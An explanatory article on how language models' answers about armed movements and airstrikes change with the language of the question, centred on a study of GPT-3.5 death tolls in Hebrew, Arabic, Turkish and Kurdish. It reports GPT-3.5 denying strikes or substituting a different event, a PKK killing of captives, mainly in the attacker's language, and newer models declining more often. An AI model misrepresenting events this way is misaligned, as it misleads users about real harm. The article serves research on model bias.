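# How language models' answers about Hamas, the PKK, the Taliban and similar armed movements change with the language of the question

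## What is being compared when one question is asked in two languages?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give answers with different content when the same question is asked in another language. Researchers have found such differences in answers about wars whose two sides speak different languages. Differences in answers about Hamas, the PKK and the Taliban are harder to judge than most because governments and news organisations disagree about what these movements are. Sometimes the model has made an error in one language, and sometimes it has switched from one contested description to another.

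Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, how many people had been killed in an Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in the Gaza Strip on 21 August 2014. They asked fifty times in Hebrew and fifty times in Arabic, giving the attacker, date and place each time. The true death toll is the same whichever language the question is in. Yet across 50 Israeli strikes, the Hebrew answers gave death tolls about a third lower, on average, than the Arabic answers.

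A question about a death toll has a correct answer even when nobody is sure of it, but it is much less clear what would count as a correct answer, in either language, when the question is what Hamas is or whether a particular strike was justified.

### The three movements

Hamas, the Islamic Resistance Movement, grew out of the Muslim Brotherhood in Gaza at the start of the first Palestinian uprising in 1987. It has governed Gaza and fought Israel, including through suicide attacks during the second uprising. On 7 October 2023 it led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and took some 250 hostages. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *The gun or the olive branch* describes a movement split between moderates, hardliners and pragmatists that still holds to armed resistance in principle but signals that it would accept a Palestinian state in the 1967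 borders. In July 2026 Hamas said it had agreed to hand its weapons to a Palestinian committee, according to Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan* (2026). The United States listed it as a foreign terrorist organisation on 8 October 1997, and it was still on the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO)* (2024). The European Union has also designated it a terrorist organisation, while Turkey and Malaysia call it a liberation group.

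The PKK, or Kurdistan Workers' Party, was founded in 1978 and took up arms against the Turkish state in 1984. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ mở đường 'ân xá có điều kiện'*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, it first sought an independent Kurdish state and later autonomy and wider rights. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. The PKK killed civilians, including schoolteachers and the families of village guards whom the state had armed. Its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to disband in February 2025. According to ČT24's *Turecký parlament schválil zákon, který by umožnil propuštění části členů PKK*, a Czech television report, the PKK announced its dissolution that May, and two months later a group of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. A Turkish law in force since 18 August 2026 suspends or defers many cases against members.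 Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reports that the law's measures apply only once the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and given up all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms this. In August 2026, Turkey, the United States and the European Union all still listed the PKK as a terrorist organisation.

The Taliban emerged in southern Afghanistan in 1994 and ruled most of the country from 1996 until the US-led invasion of 2001. They retook Kabul in August 2021 after a twenty-year insurgency that included suicide bombings and killings of civilians. They wanted a state governed by their own strict reading of Islamic law, and they now run one. Russia recognised their government in July 2025. No other country had done so by November 2026, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except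 from Russia*, although China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted Taliban ambassadors. *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (AFP, 2026) reports that many Western governments want human-rights reforms first. Recognising a government and designating a movement as terrorist are separate decisions. In November 2023, for example, the United States did not recognise the Taliban government, but the State Department did not list the movement as a terrorist organisation either.

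### Why nobody can look up who is a terrorist

States have never agreed on one legal definition of terrorism. Zinaida Miller, a professor of law and international affairs, says in Northeastern University's *Words as weapons* that some core elements of a terrorist act may have international standing, but that countries designate organisations under their own laws. She calls the term ambiguous and therefore open to political use.

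Much of the disagreement is about whether a people's right to self-determination covers armed struggle against an occupier, and whether a state's forces, and not only its opponents, can commit terrorism. Hanan Sahmoud, a Palestinian legal researcher, answers yes to both in *Unpacking Tensions and Terrorism in the Middle East* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. She reads a 1960 UN General Assembly declaration as backing armed struggle, and she argues that a later Assembly definition could fit both the Hamas assault of 7 October and Israel's retaliation in Gaza. Her piece is advocacy, and it omits the awkward fact that the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the cause. That rule settles only whether an act was a crime, and much of the dispute is about what to call the organisation that committed it.

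National lists do not fill the gap, because they were built for another purpose. The US criteria, as given on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Terrorism Resources*, require a group to engage in terrorist activity as US immigration law defines it and to threaten US nationals or US national security, which includes foreign relations and economic interests. Two governments using tests like this could agree on every fact about a group and still reach different decisions. The statement "The United States lists Hamas" can therefore be checked in any language, whereas "Hamas is a terrorist organisation" may refer to that listing or be the speaker's own judgement.

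News editors have to choose a noun for Hamas. The Associated Press and most American news organisations have called it a "militant group" since the October attack, Northeastern University reports, while more than 60 dailies owned by Alden Global Capital ran an editorial urging the press to write "terrorist organization". The argument for "terrorist" is that Hamas kills civilians on purpose, and that "militant" makes this sound like ordinary soldiering. But Jonathan Kaufman, who directs Northeastern's journalism school, holds that fairness in reporting means giving readers what they need to decide for themselves, and opening a news report with "terrorist" makes that decision for them. Both arguments seem respectable, and it would be odd to expect a language model to have resolved a disagreement that editors have not.

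The labels for the PKK are also mixed. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National calls it a "militant group" in the headline *Turkey passes law to dissolve PKK militant group* (2026), while the Turkish government calls the process that includes this law "terror-free Türkiye".

Speakers of the same language can disagree about which word fits an armed movement, so the words cannot simply be assigned by language, with "terrorist" going to Hebrew and Turkish and "resistance" to Arabic and Kurdish. In November 2026 Mansour Abbas, who leads Ra'am, an Arab party in Israel, affirmed on television that he considers Hamas a terror organisation. Magid (2026), in *Senior Hamas official says Ra’am’s Abbas ‘sold his soul to the devil’*, quotes Bassem Naim, a senior Hamas official, as replying that Abbas "describes his people's resistance as terrorism". Both men are native speakers of Arabic. A model that picked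 its label from the language of the question would in effect infer the user's politics from that language, and the inference would be wrong for some users.

### Five parts of an answer that can shift

Several features of an answer about an armed movement can change independently, so researchers who measure one learn little about the others.

Facts are things that a good enough record would settle, such as how many people died, when, and who fired. Records can conflict. For a Turkish airstrike on Sinjar in Iraq on 15 August 2018, the only Turkish news report that Steinert and Kazenwadel could find gave one death, while the conflict database they used gave five. Such a conflict is a reason to report the range, which is the same whether the question is asked in Turkish or Kurdish.

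The label is the noun an answer uses for the group or its members. In GPT-3.5's answers about Turkish airstrikes, "guerrilla" made up a larger share of the Kurdish text than of the Turkish.

Framing is what an answer selects and stresses, and it can change while every sentence stays true. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked a more open question about what had happened in each Israeli strike, "hamas" was the fourth most common word stem in the Hebrew answers but was not in the top fifteen in the Arabic answers, where "civilian" and "children" came up more often. A short attribution can also change the framing. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), a study of bias in reporting on Israel and Gaza, treats "according to Hamas run health ministry" as wording that casts doubt on a death toll without changing the number.

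Accounts of an armed movement can differ even within one language. Late in 2026, two English-language articles covered the same stalled plan for disarming Hamas. *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, leads with the Hamas spokesman, repeats the movement's commitment to the agreement and adds that Israel violates the ceasefire daily. Coughlin (2026), in *Hamas’s failure to disarm is seriously tarnishing President Trump’s legacy*, writes of "Hamas terrorists" playing for time and quotes the Israeli prime minister's office as saying that Hamas has not given up a single weapon. If one kind of account were more common in one language than in another, a model trained on both languages could pick up the difference without anyone intending it.

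A verdict is an answer that says which side is right or whether an act was justified, such as a yes or no to "Was the strike on Nuseirat justified?" Steinert and Kazenwadel asked no questions of this kind. Their closest result is that the Arabic answers more often stressed that the strikes violated international law, but an answer can report an accusation without endorsing it. Verdicts are easy to confuse with labels, but someone can call Hamas terrorist and still think a particular Israeli strike was a crime.

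The last category is the missing answer, which can be an evasion or a refusal. An evasive answer denies the event or describes a different one. GPT-3.5 did this often in Turkish. When asked about Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets, it repeatedly described 13 Turkish soldiers found dead in a cave. This refers to an episode in February 2021 in which, according to Turkey, the PKK executed 13 captives, including soldiers and police. The answer thus replaced people killed by Turkey with alleged victims of the PKK. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or the reply is that no exact figure is available, which may be the most honest response. Steinert and Kazenwadel distinguished the two and did not count a reply as evasive if it only said that the exact number was unknown.

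Comparing only the labels that answers use can miss other differences between languages. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) gives an example from outside war reporting. It compared answers across languages to questions about coercive control, a pattern of domination by a partner. At baseline, the Arabic answers named the control as often as the Hebrew ones did, but they did less to counter the woman's self-blame and less to affirm that she could act.

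### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text in many languages by predicting the next token, a fragment about as long as a syllable or a short word. A single set of parameters serves all the languages, so ChatGPT does not contain separate Hebrew and Arabic models. Even so, a fact that the model learned from Arabic text may not come out when the question is in Hebrew. The amount of training text also varies greatly by language. Steinert and Kazenwadel put English at more than half of ChatGPT's training data.

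Developers then train the model further on the behaviour they want, using example answers and ratings of its own attempts. In this stage it learns habits such as declining to take sides or replying that it has no figure. This training presumably affects verdicts and refusals more than death tolls, but it can affect those too. When Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated a small part of their test on the successor model, GPT-4, they got fewer evasive answers and fewer exact numbers. They suggest that training the model not to invent facts may be the reason.

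Chance enters when the model writes. For each possible next token $i$ the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at $T=1$ a model would give "10" as a death toll with probability 60% and "15" with probability 40%. At $T=0.6$, the setting Steinert and Kazenwadel used, the split becomes roughly 66 to 34. As $T$ approaches zero, the model gives "10" almost every time. In this invented example, two people who ask the same question in the same language at $T=0.6$ get different death tolls about 45% of the time. A screenshot of one Hebrew answer beside one Arabic answer is therefore almost worthless as evidence about language, which is why the researchers asked each question fifty times.

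Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means the system searches the web or another collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. Retrieval can help with obscure events, which the training text rarely covers, although searches in Hebrew and Arabic may return different pages. It matters even more for recent events. Without it, a model whose training text ends in 2024 cannot report that the PKK has announced its dissolution or that Russia recognises the Taliban government. If such a model describes the PKK as an active insurgency, the answer is out of date whether it is in Turkish or Kurdish.

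## Do reported death tolls change with the language?

GPT-3.5 reported different death tolls depending on the language of the question. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a gap of about a third between its Hebrew and Arabic answers about Israeli airstrikes. They found a similar gap for Turkish airstrikes, with lower death tolls in Turkish than in Kurdish. They posted a small version of the study in July 2023, with ten strikes per conflict, and enlarged it to fifty for the *Journal of Peace Research*. Nearly all the direct evidence on language and death tolls comes from this one study.

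Before they looked, the researchers expected models to give lower death tolls, or fewer figures, in the attacker's language. A government that has bombed a village has reasons to play down the death toll, since a high one can bring protest at home and sanctions from abroad. The group that lost people has reasons to publicise the toll and sometimes to inflate it. If each side mostly writes in its own language, a model trained on both should have picked up this difference.

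### How to get a death toll out of a chatbot

The strikes come from the Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a catalogue of deadly events in armed conflicts that records where each one happened, down to the village. The researchers searched the catalogue for airstrikes and randomly selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds. They took the attacker, date and place in each question from the strike's entry. One question, for example, was how many people died in the Turkish strike on Midyat on 8 August 2015.

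Airstrikes suit the purpose because people often dispute the death toll but seldom the attacker, since only Israel and Turkey have air forces among the parties to these two conflicts. The pairing of the conflicts is also clever, because the attacker's language has fewer speakers in one and more in the other. Hebrew has about 9 million speakers and Arabic roughly 380 million, while Turkish has 90 to 100 million and Kurmanji, the form of Kurdish in the test, has 15 to 20 million. If GPT-3.5 simply gave higher numbers in whichever language it had been trained on more, it would give higher tolls in Arabic, the language of the side attacked in Gaza, but in Turkish, the language of the attacker, in the other conflict.

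For each of the four languages, an automated script then did the following:

1. GPT-3.5 translated a role instruction, "You are an expert of quantitative military history", from English into the query language, at a temperature of zero.
2. GPT-3.5 translated the question about the strike in the same way.
3. A fresh session received the translated role and question, with no English in it, and replied in the query language. The script repeated this 50 times for every strike at a temperature of 0.6.
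4. GPT-3.5 translated the replies back into English.

The researchers asked about 100 strikes in two languages each, repeating each question 50 times per language, for a total of 10,000 replies. They manually recorded the deaths, injuries and civilian deaths given in each reply. Native speakers checked a random sample of the questions and answers in every language.

With a standard opening such as "You are a helpful assistant", too many of GPT-3.5's replies contained no exact number, and the number of such replies varied with the language. Steinert and Kazenwadel therefore told the model to act as a military historian and, of the several wordings they tried, used the one that most often produced a figure. They assume that this has about the same effect as a user who keeps pressing for an exact number in a longer chat. That may be right, but the results cover only answers GPT-3.5 gave when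 pushed for a number, and someone who asked once in an ordinary chat would probably have got vaguer replies.

### What "34% lower" means

For each strike, the researchers averaged the death tolls given in each language, leaving out replies that gave none. They then averaged the difference between the two languages over all strikes. The table shows their published results beside those of the 2023 preprint.

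| | Hebrew and Arabic | Turkish and Kurdish |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in death tolls, preprint (10 strikes) | 26 ± 9% | 28 ± 12% |
| Gap in death tolls, article (50 strikes) | 34 ± 11% | 33 ± 12% |
| Evasive answers, preprint | 29 in Hebrew, 5 in Arabic | 38 in Turkish, 0 in Kurdish |
| Evasive answers, article | 50 in Hebrew, 7 in Arabic | 52 in Turkish, 0 in Kurdish |

The preprint's headline figure for both conflicts together was 27 ± 11%.

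An ordinary reader will take "34% lower in Hebrew" to mean that Hebrew answers gave 66 deaths for every 100 in the Arabic ones. That isn't quite what it means. A note in the article has the formula:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bar{x}_{i,\text{Arabic}}-\bar{x}_{i,\text{Hebrew}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{x}_{i,\text{Arabic}}+\bar{x}_{i,\text{Hebrew}}\right)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{i,\text{Arabic}}$ is the average death toll for strike $i$ in the Arabic replies, and $N$ is the number of strikes for which GPT-3.5 gave figures in both languages. The formula divides the difference by the mean of the two estimates.

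Suppose the replies about one strike average 14 deaths in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew. The difference is 4 and the mean is 12, so the gap is 4/12, or 33%. The same two averages can also be described by saying that the Hebrew average is 29% lower than the Arabic one, or that the Arabic average is 40% higher than the Hebrew one.

Dividing the gap by the mean of the two figures treats both languages equally and limits the effect of extreme cases. For example, answers might report 20 deaths in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew for one strike, and 10 in Arabic and 20 in Hebrew for another. Measured against the Arabic figures, the Hebrew figures differ by −50% and +100%, which averages to +25%, as if Hebrew answers ran higher overall. Measured against the mean, the gaps are 67% in opposite directions, so they cancel. If a strike has one death in Hebrew and ten in Arabic, the Arabic figure is 900% higher than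 the Hebrew one, and a single strike like that could swamp the average. The study's formula counts that gap as 164%, and no gap can exceed 200%.

The result is hard to express in everyday language. If every Israeli strike had shown the average gap of 34%, the Hebrew figures would have been about 29% below the Arabic ones or, equivalently, the Arabic figures about 41% above the Hebrew ones. For the Turkish strikes, the corresponding percentages are 28% and 40%.

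The version of the finding that reached most readers is imprecise. The University of Zurich's press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, quotes Steinert himself as saying that the Arabic estimates were "34% higher" on average. The Jerusalem Post repeated the quotation, and blue News (2024), a Swiss news site, rounded it to "one third higher". If anything, these figures understate the finding, and the imprecision matters little. A bigger problem is that blue News wrote of casualty figures "for the Middle East conflict". The questions were about single strikes, and the Israeli ones whose dates appear in the article took place between 2011 and 2019. But blue News published in November 2024, more than a year into the war in Gaza, and a reader could easily have thought that ChatGPT was giving different totals for that war.

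The number after the ± is a standard error, a measure of how much the average might change if the researchers drew another set of strikes. Two standard errors either side of the average give a rough 95% range of 12% to 56% for the Israeli strikes and 9% to 57% for the Turkish ones. A true gap of zero is therefore unlikely, but "about a third" is a rough estimate, and the gap could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than half.

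The average is also a poor guide to any one strike. If all 50 Israeli strikes went into it, a standard error of 11 points means that the gaps for single strikes typically lay about 78 points from the mean (11 times the square root of 50), so the Hebrew figure was probably higher for quite a few strikes. Among the preprint's ten Israeli strikes, the Arabic figure was higher for eight and the Hebrew figure for one, and GPT-3.5 gave numbers only in Arabic for the tenth. Among its ten Turkish strikes, the Kurdish figure was higher for seven and the Turkish figure for two, and the tenth had numbers only in Kurdish. The standard errors did not shrink when the sample grew, although five times as many strikes should have cut them to 4 or 5 points if the new strikes had behaved like the old ones. Either the new strikes were much more erratic or the calculation changed between the versions.

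The difference in reported injuries between Hebrew and Arabic reversed when the sample grew to 50 strikes. In the preprint, which used a smaller sample, the Hebrew replies gave slightly more injured people than the Arabic replies. Steinert and Kazenwadel reasonably suggested that Hebrew sources might report as injured some of the people whom Arabic sources report as killed. With 50 strikes, the Arabic replies gave more injured people as well as more civilian deaths, so that explanation is probably unnecessary. Higher civilian death tolls in Arabic and Kurdish appear in both versions.

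The higher figure is not necessarily the more accurate one. For the Israeli strikes, GPT-3.5's death tolls in both Hebrew and Arabic were well above those in Arabic news reports from the days after each attack, so the lower Hebrew figures were, if anything, closer to the record. Steinert and Kazenwadel worry that people in the attacking country will underestimate the harm to people from the strikes. The figures alone don't support this worry for Israel, because a Hebrew speaker who believed GPT-3.5 would have overestimated the toll, though by less than an Arabic speaker. The worry applies much better to the evasive answers than to the death tolls.

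### When GPT-3.5 denied the strike or described another attack

Evasive answers were far more common in the attacker's language, with 50 in Hebrew against 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish against none in Kurdish. The UCDP relies on international news reports, so every strike in the sample had been covered internationally, not just locally.

It is less clear what the counts refer to. They can't be strikes, because one count is 52 and there were only 50 Turkish strikes. Steinert and Kazenwadel call them "responses", and the script collected 2,500 responses per language in each conflict, so on a literal reading GPT-3.5 evaded the question in 2% of its Hebrew replies. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gap grows to more than 50% on average if evasive answers count as zero deaths. Zeros in 2% of the replies, spread evenly over the strikes, would only move the Hebrew–Arabic gap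 from 34% to about 36%.

The article's figures may be percentages rather than counts. In the preprint, ten strikes and ten repetitions made exactly 100 replies per language, so the 29 evasive answers in Hebrew and 38 in Turkish were also 29% and 38% of the replies. With shares like those, counting evasions as zeros does carry the gap past 50%. If the article's figures are percentages as well, GPT-3.5 evaded about half of the questions in Hebrew and in Turkish. This seems the likelier reading, since a fall from 29% to 2% between two runs of much the same test would be strange. But the remark about 50% was already in the preprint and may have been carried into the article without a fresh calculation. Steinert and Kazenwadel have put their logs in a public archive, so a recount could settle the matter. Evasion rates differ greatly between the languages on either reading, but a Hebrew speaker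 may have met an evasion once in fifty questions or every other time.

In the preprint, Steinert and Kazenwadel argue for counting an evasive answer as zero deaths by comparing chatbots with search engines. Someone who searches the web for a little-reported strike gets few results, but the strike is still among them. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that no such strike took place will conclude that nobody died in it. This argument is fair for flat denials, but it works less well for answers that describe a different attack, because the user still gets a death toll, though for the wrong event.

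The clearest example is the Turkish replies that answered questions about airstrikes by citing the 13 captives killed in a cave. Thirteen is a plausible toll for an airstrike, so if the script had taken the first number from each reply, these answers would have counted toward the Turkish average and in some cases narrowed the gap with Kurdish. Hand coding excluded them, so the 33% gap doesn't reflect what is arguably GPT-3.5's worst error in Turkish.

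GPT-3.5 was also more likely to give a vague answer, or to reply that it did not know the exact number, when asked in the attacker's language. These replies are included in neither the averages nor the evasive counts. A strike's Hebrew or Turkish average may therefore rest on many fewer than 50 replies. Users who asked in Hebrew or Turkish were also less likely to get any figure.

### In this test only states attack

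The attacker in all 100 strikes is a state, Israel in one conflict and Turkey in the other, so the study doesn't show how GPT-3.5 reported attacks by Hamas or the PKK. Because Hebrew is the attacker's language in every Israeli strike and Turkish in every Turkish one, two explanations fit the data equally well. GPT-3.5 may have given lower death tolls in the attacker's language, or its answers about these conflicts may have run higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and higher in Kurdish than in Turkish, regardless of who attacked. The comparison of large and small languages doesn't settle this, because it only rules out the amount of text in each language as the sole cause.

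Questions about attacks by the armed movements would show whether the attacker's language lowers the reported death toll or Arabic answers run higher regardless of the attacker. The same script could be used in Hebrew and Arabic to ask about a Hamas bombing that killed Israelis. The Arabic figure should be lower than the Hebrew one under the first explanation and higher under the second. A PKK bombing would allow the same test in Turkish and Kurdish.

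Armed movements don't always want to play down what they have done, which complicates the prediction. Steinert and Kazenwadel note that attackers sometimes exaggerate their violence to spread fear, and that terrorist groups are especially prone to this. A movement's boasts could then push the number up in its own language, so a higher Arabic figure for a Hamas attack would have two possible causes. Reports of the 7 October assault in both languages have repeated its death toll so often that a model would probably give much the same figure in each. A smaller, older attack would be a better test, since GPT-3.5 had trouble with such events when the attacker was a state. But a model may have no numbers to give. When the researchers tried their method on arrests during the two conflicts, the replies contained too few figures to analyse.

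The Taliban are missing for a different reason. Steinert and Kazenwadel excluded wars in which English-speaking countries took part, including the one in Afghanistan, because language models perform much better in English. That is reasonable for a study of two mid-sized conflicts, but it means the study doesn't show whether the reported death toll from an American airstrike in Helmand or a Taliban bombing in Kabul changes between Pashto, Dari and English.

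A gap of a third may not be typical of other wars. The researchers describe their two conflicts as "most likely cases", where such a gap would be easiest to find because the opposing sides speak different languages. They add that airstrikes may be unusually prone to such gaps, since the death tolls are hard to verify and the press covers airstrikes more than smaller attacks. The Jerusalem Post reported both caveats.

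### GPT-4 and the models since

GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the article came out, so Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated part of the test on GPT-4, with ten of the strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 also gave higher average death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew and in Kurdish than in Turkish, and its answers were again evasive more often in Hebrew and Turkish.

This shows little beyond the direction of the gap. The article's discussion of the rerun gives no percentage, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 did better or worse than GPT-3.5 on this measure. Ten strikes is also a small sample, and the preprint's injury figures, which also came from ten strikes, went in the opposite direction to the one expected. GPT-4 also gave fewer exact numbers, so there were fewer to average. The researchers call the result tentative, which seems about right.

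GPT-4 is more reluctant than GPT-3.5 to give a death toll, which also complicates comparing the two. A model that declines to guess will invent fewer death tolls but also give fewer useful answers. If it declines more often in Hebrew than in Arabic, part of the difference between the languages is whether the user gets a number at all. Anyone who reruns the test on a newer model should report both the death tolls it gives and how often it declines in each language.

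No published study appears to have tested whether reported death tolls change with the language in a model from 2025 or 2026, or to have run such a test on attacks by Hamas, the PKK or the Taliban. Recent work on language and conflict has mostly measured opinions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, covers disputes in several regions in the local languages, but it records which side an answer took, not how many deaths it reported.

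The closest thing to an update is Chupilkin (2026), *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, which covers the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war, half leaning towards Russia and half towards Ukraine. Each model was given each statement ten times in each of 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully on Ukraine's side) to 100 (fully on Russia's), the models averaged about −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian.

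That is a sizeable difference in models released about three years after the original test, and it concerns a war in which Steinert and Kazenwadel thought the language divide was less clear-cut, because people in both countries speak Russian. Newer models may therefore still be influenced by the language of the question. But agreeing with a statement such as "Russia was justified in using military force to prevent Ukraine from joining NATO" is a judgement that can't be checked against a record. A model's answers to such questions could change with the language while the death toll it gives stays the same, particularly if it looks the strike up.

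Retrieval is the biggest change since 2023. It could close the gap, or recreate it if a Hebrew search finds nothing where an Arabic one finds the original news report. A rerun with search on and then off would show which happens. Steinert and Kazenwadel have published their query script and data, so the rerun would not be hard to set up, and most of the work would be reading the replies.

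## Are the groups themselves described differently?

GPT-3.5 also used different words for the airstrikes, and for Hamas, the PKK and their members, depending on the language. Steinert and Kazenwadel found this by asking their more open question, "What happened in the Israeli airstrike on date X in location Y?" For this question, they told the model it was a helpful advisor, not a military historian. They counted the words in the answers, leaving out filler words and counting forms such as "civilian" and "civilians" as the same word. They also coded mentions of dead civilians and children by hand.

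| What the answers mention | Israeli strikes | Turkish strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The movement's name | "hamas" is the fourth most common stem in Hebrew and outside the top 15 in Arabic | "pkk" is more common in Turkish than in Kurdish |
| "Terrorist" | more than 6 times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic | 8% more often in Turkish than in Kurdish |
| Civilian casualties | more than twice as often in Arabic as in Hebrew | about 50% more often in Kurdish than in Turkish |
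| Killed children | 6 times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew | 10 times as often in Kurdish as in Turkish |

The Arabic answers mentioned women among the victims three times as often as the Hebrew ones, and international condemnation of the strikes 11 times as often. The United Nations came up 13 times in Arabic and never in Hebrew. On the Turkish-Kurdish conflict, the Kurdish answers used "guerrilla" and "kurd" more often than the Turkish ones, and only the Kurdish answers used "innocent". "Kurd" was the fourth most common stem in Kurdish but outside the top 15 in Turkish.

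In both conflicts, the answers in the targeted group's language said more about dead civilians and children. But the use of "terrorist" differed by only 8% between the Turkish and Kurdish answers. It is the Turkish government's standard word for the PKK, so if GPT-3.5 had simply picked up each side's vocabulary with its language, the word should have been very common in the Turkish answers and nearly absent from the Kurdish ones.

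The 8% gap between Kurdish and Turkish may be due to chance. Steinert and Kazenwadel put error bars on their most common words by assuming that a count of $n$ has a chance uncertainty of about $\sqrt{n}$. By the same rule, if "terrorist" came up 100 times in Kurdish and 108 times in Turkish, the difference would be 8, with an uncertainty of $\sqrt{208}$, or about 14. The Kurdish answers would need about 1,300 mentions before an 8% gap was twice its uncertainty. The number needed is even higher if we allow for the fact that an answer that uses the word once is likely to use it again. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the sixfold gap between Hebrew and Arabic, unless the word was very rare in both.

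### Why a word count is not a judgement of the group

"Terrorist" was six times as common in Hebrew, but that doesn't show that GPT-3.5 described Hamas as terrorist in Hebrew and not in Arabic. Three sentences could each add one to the total: "The terrorists fired rockets", "Israel said it had hit terrorist targets" and "Officials in Gaza called the strike a terrorist act". The first applies the label, the second reports that Israel applied it, and the third reports that officials in Gaza applied it to an Israeli strike.

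A movement's name is harder still to interpret. A Hebrew answer might report that Israel struck a Hamas weapons store, while an Arabic answer might report that the strike killed three children in the house next door. Both could be true, and neither contains an opinion of Hamas. The Arabic answers may also have used other names for the movement, such as "the resistance" or the Qassam Brigades, its armed wing. "Hamas" would then rank lower on the list even if the answers mentioned the movement just as often. Steinert and Kazenwadel don't discuss "resistance", although it is the obvious counterpart to "terrorist".

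Some of the Turkish mentions of the PKK and of terrorists may refer to the 13 captives in the cave rather than to an airstrike, since GPT-3.5 also brought up that episode when asked for death tolls.

So the counts are good evidence about emphasis, but to learn what a model calls the group, a researcher has to ask it.

### Asking outright whether a group is terrorist

Ayan, Ölmez and colleagues (2025) tested this for the PKK in *Yapay Zekâ Sistemlerinin Türkiye’nin Güvenlik Meselelerine Yaklaşımı*, a Turkish study of how language models treat Turkey's security disputes. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral ten questions, including "Is the PKK a terrorist organisation?" They put each question to each model 50 times in each of five languages (Turkish, English, Spanish, Greek and Russian), which produced 12,500 answers. They told the models to choose "yes", "no" or "controversial",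 and recorded anything else as "other".

The Turkish answers to the questions about terrorist organisations were typically "yes", while the answers in the other four languages leaned towards "controversial". Claude mostly answered "controversial" across the whole set of questions, and Gemini took firmer positions.

This is the closest to a direct measurement of the label, and the shift looks large. It is hard to interpret, though, because "yes" may refer to a legal listing or express a judgement. The law where each language is spoken does not seem to explain the shift. The United States and the European Union, which includes Spain and Greece, list the PKK as Turkey does, so models reporting local law should have answered "yes" in English, Spanish and Greek as well as in Turkish.

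The pattern also covers a second organisation, since another question asked whether FETÖ is a terrorist organisation. FETÖ is the Turkish government's name for the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom it blames for the attempted coup of 2016. Neither the United States nor the European Union lists them as terrorists, so "controversial" is a fair one-word description of that label outside Turkey, but it describes the PKK's legal status much less accurately. A contrast between Turkish and the other languages that combines both groups may therefore overstate the shift for the PKK.

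All four authors work for the communications directorate of the Turkish Presidency, and they introduce the PKK as an internationally recognised terrorist organisation. Their employer has an obvious interest in the answers, but that is no reason to think they miscounted, and the design is simple enough for anyone to repeat. The study should be repeated anyway, because they collected the answers before Google dropped the name Bard for its chatbot in February 2024. It compares Turkish speakers with outsiders but leaves out Kurdish, so it cannot show whether Turkish and Kurdish speakers get different answers about the PKK.

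Another of their questions was about the threat from the YPG, a Syrian Kurdish militia that Turkey regards as part of the PKK and that the United States armed against Islamic State. The YPG would be an especially good test of whether the label changes with the language, because governments disagree about the group, but a question about the threat it poses doesn't test what models call it.

Researchers have asked chatbots directly about the other movements, but without comparing languages. In the GPT-3.5 era, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked five chatbots "Is Hamas a terrorist organization?" and "Is Israel a terrorist state?" ADL's *AI Chatbots* judged whether the two answers were equally detailed, but did not assess whether they were "yes" or "no". ChatGPT and Gemini wrote at length about Israel and briefly about Hamas,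 and Claude did the opposite. No published test appears to have asked the question about Hamas in both Hebrew and Arabic, though this would be easy to do.

MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of a conservative American media watchdog, reported in April that Gemini and Claude had included arguments against the terrorist label for Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement that the United States lists as terrorist. It contrasted them with Grok, Meta AI, Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The project treats any such argument as a failing, which is a political position, but its comparison is still useful. If two chatbots can handle the same label differently in the same language, comparing a Hebrew answer from one with an Arabic answer from the other gives no evidence about the effect of language.

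Models' association of Arabs with terrorism hardly changes with the language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models write debate arguments and recorded which ethnic group they attached each stereotype to. They picked Arabs for terrorism more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, and 78.5% of the time in the other, GPT-4o in Arabic. Choosing evenly among the groups would have given 20%. The test could detect language effects, since one model attached most stereotypes about women's rights to Arabs in English but to Indians in Hindi. These results concern an ethnic group, not a movement, so they don't show how any model describes Hamas, but they make it unwise to assume that a model stops linking Arabs with terrorism when it writes in Arabic.

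### What happens to "terrorist" in translation

Labels are easier to check in a translation because it should be faithful to a source text. If a Hebrew article uses "terrorist" and the English version uses "militant", the translator has changed the label, whatever one thinks of the group.

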